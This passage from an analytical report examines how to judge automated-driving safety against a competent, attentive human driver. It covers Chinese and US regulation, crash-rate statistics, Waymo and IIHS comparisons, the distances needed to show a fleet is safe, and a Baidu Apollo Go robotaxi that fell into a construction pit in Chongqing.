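This defence works well for the review of the safety case but less well for the confirmatory tests, where a laboratory could measure most of what matters and publish the limits in advance. It also depends on monitoring to catch what inspectors miss, such as a trailer that nobody thought of. China has started work on a mandatory standard for sending data on safety events from cars to company platforms and a national platform. That project began on 30 September 2026 and also has 18 months to finish, so the standard may not be ready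 until the end of March 2028. For at least the first nine months after GB 44721-2026 takes effect, officials may be exercising their discretion without the data that is supposed to correct their mistakes.

The United States does not require prior approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which by law must be objective and specific. Self-certification depends on such rules, because a company cannot easily certify that its own car is "sufficiently" safe, and a regulator who doubts the certificate needs a test that anybody can repeat. When Sidley wrote, the federal standards covered many parts of the car, but there was no national standard for how safely an ADS must drive, and the regulator was still working towards "truly objective" requirements.

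China could make its decisions more predictable without giving up the safety case. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe "acceptable means of compliance", non-binding procedures that a regulator publishes and will accept as proof. A company may instead use a method it thinks is better, but has to show that the result is equally safe. MIIT has promised to keep improving its test methods, and it could publish such procedures for common problems, including how to show that an ADS will not switch on while the car is towing a trailer.

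## What crash records show about the benchmark

Once cars with an ADS are on the road, their crashes provide a way to test the claim that the inspectors accepted. An ADS that is as safe as a competent and attentive driver should crash no more often per kilometre than such a driver. But ordinary crash statistics give no rate for such drivers.

### Why crash rates describe average drivers

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. For human drivers, the crashes usually come from police reports and the distance from estimates of all the traffic in an area. Police may note that a driver who crashed was drunk, but traffic counts don't show whether passing drivers are drunk, tired or reading a message. Researchers can therefore exclude drunk drivers' crashes from the crash count, but can't exclude the kilometres those drivers travelled from the total distance.

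In the earlier invented example, drivers had 100 crashes in 100 million km. Impaired and distracted drivers had 40 of those crashes but covered only a tenth of the distance, so everyone else had a rate of 67 per 100 million km. If impaired and distracted drivers had instead covered four tenths of the distance, the crash reports would be identical, but everyone else would have had 60 crashes in 60 million km, or 100 per 100 million km. That is the same rate as for all drivers together, so impairment and distraction would have made no difference to the crash rate.

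### A rate for attentive drivers

Cameras inside cars can supply the driving distance that crash records lack, because they also record driving without crashes. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) uses results from SHRP2, the American collection of driving recordings. Analysts had classified what the driver was doing in 905 crashes and 19,732 short stretches of driving without a crash. Goodall calls sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving "model driving", which is close to what the Chinese standard describes.

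Model driving accounted for 12.3% of the crashes and, by Goodall's calculation, 18.7% of the ordinary driving. Its crash rate relative to all driving is therefore:

0.123 ÷ 0.187 = 0.66

Goodall rounds this to a one-third reduction, from 20.2 to 13.5 crashes per million miles. Counting only the model drivers' crashes but dividing by all drivers' distance would give a reduction of 88%.

Attention explains nearly all of the difference. Removing distracted driving alone lowers the rate by a third, compared with only half a percent for removing drunk driving alone. Drivers in this sample were distracted in 52% of the ordinary stretches.

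The figure is less reliable for serious crashes because the recordings include low-speed bumps that did no damage, and alcohol plays a much larger part in deaths than in bumps. Goodall's list of possible targets applies the same one-third reduction to injuries and deaths, but the real reduction for deaths could be considerably larger. The estimate is also of little use for judging competence, since it counts a newly licensed nineteen-year-old as a model driver while alert and cautious.

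### Matching roads, vehicles and reports

An ADS needs to be compared with humans doing the same kind of driving. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, on the streets where its robotaxis operate. A robotaxi with 4 per million miles would be below the human rate in San Francisco but at about twice the human rate in Phoenix. Motorways also need their own baseline. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, have calculated separate American rates for freeways and surface streets. An L3 motorway system in China would need a human crash rate for Chinese motorways.

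The age of the vehicles also matters. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, but 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. A fair test of the software should not credit it with safety benefits that come from the vehicle, such as better brakes.

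Reporting differs even more. Robotaxi companies in the United States have had to report minor scrapes that people rarely report to the police, while people do not report about a third of injury crashes. Raw crash counts therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles, because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet that crashed as often as people would also have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make it look about three quarters worse than people.

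### How far a fleet has to drive

Suppose a fleet drives *n* km without a death. If its true rate is *r* deaths per km, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below:

upper bound = 3/*n*

To show a rate below one death per 100 million km, the fleet must cover 300 million km without a death. A stricter benchmark requires a longer distance:

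| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million km | Distance without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver (illustrative) | 1 | 300 million km |
| A third lower | 0.67 | 450 million km |
| Half | 0.5 | 600 million km |

One death along the way raises the 300 million to about 474 million, even if a drunk driver ran into the robotaxi from behind.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph. They concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before launch.

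A system that is safer than the benchmark can easily fail this test. An ADS twice as safe as the first benchmark in the table would average 1.5 deaths per 300 million km, and would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without one. Even an ADS ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A death in the first 300 million km is therefore poor evidence that a system falls short of the benchmark. Nor does a clean record over 30 million km provide good evidence that a system meets it.

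Minor crashes allow a much earlier comparison because they are so common. Goodall calculates that 222,400 miles without any crash would be enough to match the model driver. But that calculation includes even minor collisions, and a car that never hits a bollard may still be dangerous at 100 km/h. Injury crashes are a sensible compromise because they are serious but still frequent enough to measure.

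### What a software update does to the count

The formula assumes that *r* stays the same over the whole distance, but a software update can change it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version that did the driving. Under that view, the distance count restarts with every update. If 10,000 cars each drive 100 km a day and get new software every month, each version covers 30 million km. That is a tenth of what the simplest benchmark in the table requires, so no version would qualify.

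Starting from zero is too strict if an update only corrects how the car reads parking signs, but it is hard to know that the update changed nothing else. Engineers can argue fairly well that it didn't if a separate module reads the signs, but much less well if they have retrained an end-to-end system.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) quantifies the effect of that doubt. Suppose version A has driven about 69 million miles without a death, and the engineers want 95% confidence that version B meets the American death rate. (The starting figure is well below 275 million because the method also counts the engineers' confidence before the driving began.) If they are certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles of testing, and few engineers could honestly claim to be more than 99% sure about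 a major update.

The same problem arises when driving conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) presents a cautious method for reusing part of the old evidence, and applies it to a car that stays in one city as daylight hours change with the seasons. A Chinese company expanding from Shenzhen to Harbin would face a bigger problem, because both the software and the weather would be new.

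Pooling crash records from all software versions gives more miles to analyze but can hide a bad update. If earlier versions had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and the newest had 1.2 over 20 million, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.6 to 0.64, even though the newest version's rate was twice that of the earlier ones.

### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

Waymo has the longest published record that outsiders can check. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, and counts crashes regardless of fault. Its human baseline comes from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, and covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo weights this baseline towards the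 districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

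In collisions with other vehicles, Waymo's advantage was greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 expected from the baseline. The advantage was smallest in front-to-rear collisions, where its cars had 88 injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% lower than the baseline.

The method has gaps. Waymo cannot compare its cars with human drivers at the same time of day, because the public traffic figures are annual averages. It pools results from different software versions. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police data would not list an untouched car. If a robotaxi stopped for no reason and two cars behind it collided with each other, that crash would not count.

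The crash record is also too limited to draw conclusions about deaths. Waymo has driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed, but their figure assumes that no deaths occur and that the system stays the same. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes.

### The independent analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. It covers a shorter period, 2021 to 2024, in which Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. To deal with the reporting problem, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars.

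Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. The sample is too small to give precise estimates for less common crashes, such as those with cyclists. There were only three of these, and the estimate ranges from 62% fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many.

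The absence of fatal crashes in those 50 million miles is weak evidence of safer driving. The human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would bring 1.1 involvements on average, and none about a third of the time.

IIHS made its own judgements in the analysis, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its own crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies could not be compared because they have to report crashes but not distance driven.

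*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require the missing data on distance driven. It uses a language model to classify the reports, so it can include every company. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers, the two are equally common. The driverless cars' ratio is what one would expect from a driver who watches the road, but it doesn't show whether the system matched an attentive person or surpassed one.

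Jang also examined the effect of empty cars. A robotaxi's crashes between trips look milder because nobody is inside to be injured. In Jang's data, 28% of the driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human drivers' crashes, and empty cars explain about 42% of that gap. Waymo's best answer is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

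### Waymo and the attentive driver

Both analyses use average drivers as the baseline. Teoh and colleagues distinguish this baseline from "how well a human could drive". Waymo simulates an attentive driver for its own tests but has no crash rate for one, which it says is because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

Goodall's one-third reduction allows a rough comparison:

| Crashes per million miles | Average driver | Attentive driver (a third lower) | Waymo | Waymo against attentive driver |
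|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's data, injury crashes | 3.77 | 2.53 | 0.67 | 73% fewer |
| IIHS, crashes worth reporting | 4.06 | 2.72 | 1.28 | 53% fewer |
| IIHS, San Francisco only | 2.40 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 3% fewer |

The first row is good evidence that Waymo's system is safer overall than an attentive person on these streets. It would not be safer if attentive drivers had at least 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers. Goodall's estimate of the difference is far smaller, though his data can't rule out one that large for injuries.

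The advantage practically disappears in the third row, mostly because of the baseline. Waymo's figure for people in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS have 1.27, less than a fifth of that. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its baseline towards the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's choice matches the benchmark better, since a competent driver should face the same streets as the ADS. But the result depends heavily on this choice, which few readers of the headline would notice.

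If the Chinese standard is read as applying to each scenario separately, front-to-rear crashes also matter. Reducing the human figure by a third leaves 113 injury crashes, compared with Waymo's 88. If attentive drivers had half as many as average drivers, they would have 85, slightly fewer than Waymo. In most of Waymo's crashes, someone probably ran into the robotaxi, as happened in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS data. An attentive driver can't prevent all such crashes, but can prevent some by braking early and gently.

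### What is missing for China

These results don't transfer directly to Chinese roads. Waymo's figures come from five American areas with little snow, and they exclude freeways, where the Chinese standard's L3 rules are most detailed. American streets also have far fewer electric bicycles, so a system that drives well in Phoenix has had little exposure to riders coming the wrong way along a cycle lane, as may happen in Chengdu.

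China has no public national file of ADS crashes like the American one. The planned standard for sending data on safety events to a national platform would not necessarily make the data public. Robotaxi operators announce their ride counts and total distance driven, but outsiders would also need a complete list of crashes over the same distance to calculate a crash rate. No Chinese operator appears to have published both in a form outsiders can check. There is also a gap in the data for the human baseline, which would need crash counts and traffic volumes for the same Chinese streets.

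An operator that wanted to fill the gap would have to define its terms. "One airbag deployment every so many kilometres" could refer to deployments in the operator's own cars or in any vehicle in the crash. For Waymo, the count for any vehicle is about six times the count for its own cars.

Even less is public about the two L3 models that received conditional permission in 2025. Their total distance is of little use because a person drives much of it. Their makers would have to publish the distance driven with the ADS active, the number of intervention requests, and the crashes during and shortly after each handover. The American rules count a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A Chinese count that stopped at the moment of takeover would miss crashes that happened two seconds later, before the driver understood the situation.

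For now, then, nobody outside the companies and the authorities can say from crash records whether any ADS in China meets the benchmark.

### A robotaxi in a construction pit

A single incident can still show something about how an automated vehicle drives. In August 2025, a driverless taxi from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. Its passenger was unhurt.

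What a competent and attentive driver would have done depends on what the driver could see. If barriers closed off the pit, such a driver would have stopped before reaching them. At 30 km/h, even a driver who takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, as in the UN's reaction-time model, and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops within 17 m. A row of barriers is visible from much further away, so the ADS would have failed in a situation that a learner could handle easily.

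If someone had moved the barriers and left an open hole in a dark street, it is less clear that a competent driver would have avoided it. A hole has no surface facing the driver, so it shows up late in the headlights. A competent driver might still have suspected a hazard from heaped earth, parked diggers or a missing strip of road, and slowed to walking pace. The two UN driver models don't apply here because they deal only with other vehicles. An investigator would need the car's speed, its camera images and a record of how the software classified the pit.

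The fall would not appear in a count of injury crashes because nobody was injured, and repeated falls would also go uncounted if no passenger was hurt. A single fall also cannot establish a crash rate. But if the barriers were in place, an assessor would not need 300 million km of driving to conclude that the car had driven worse than a competent and attentive person would have on that street.
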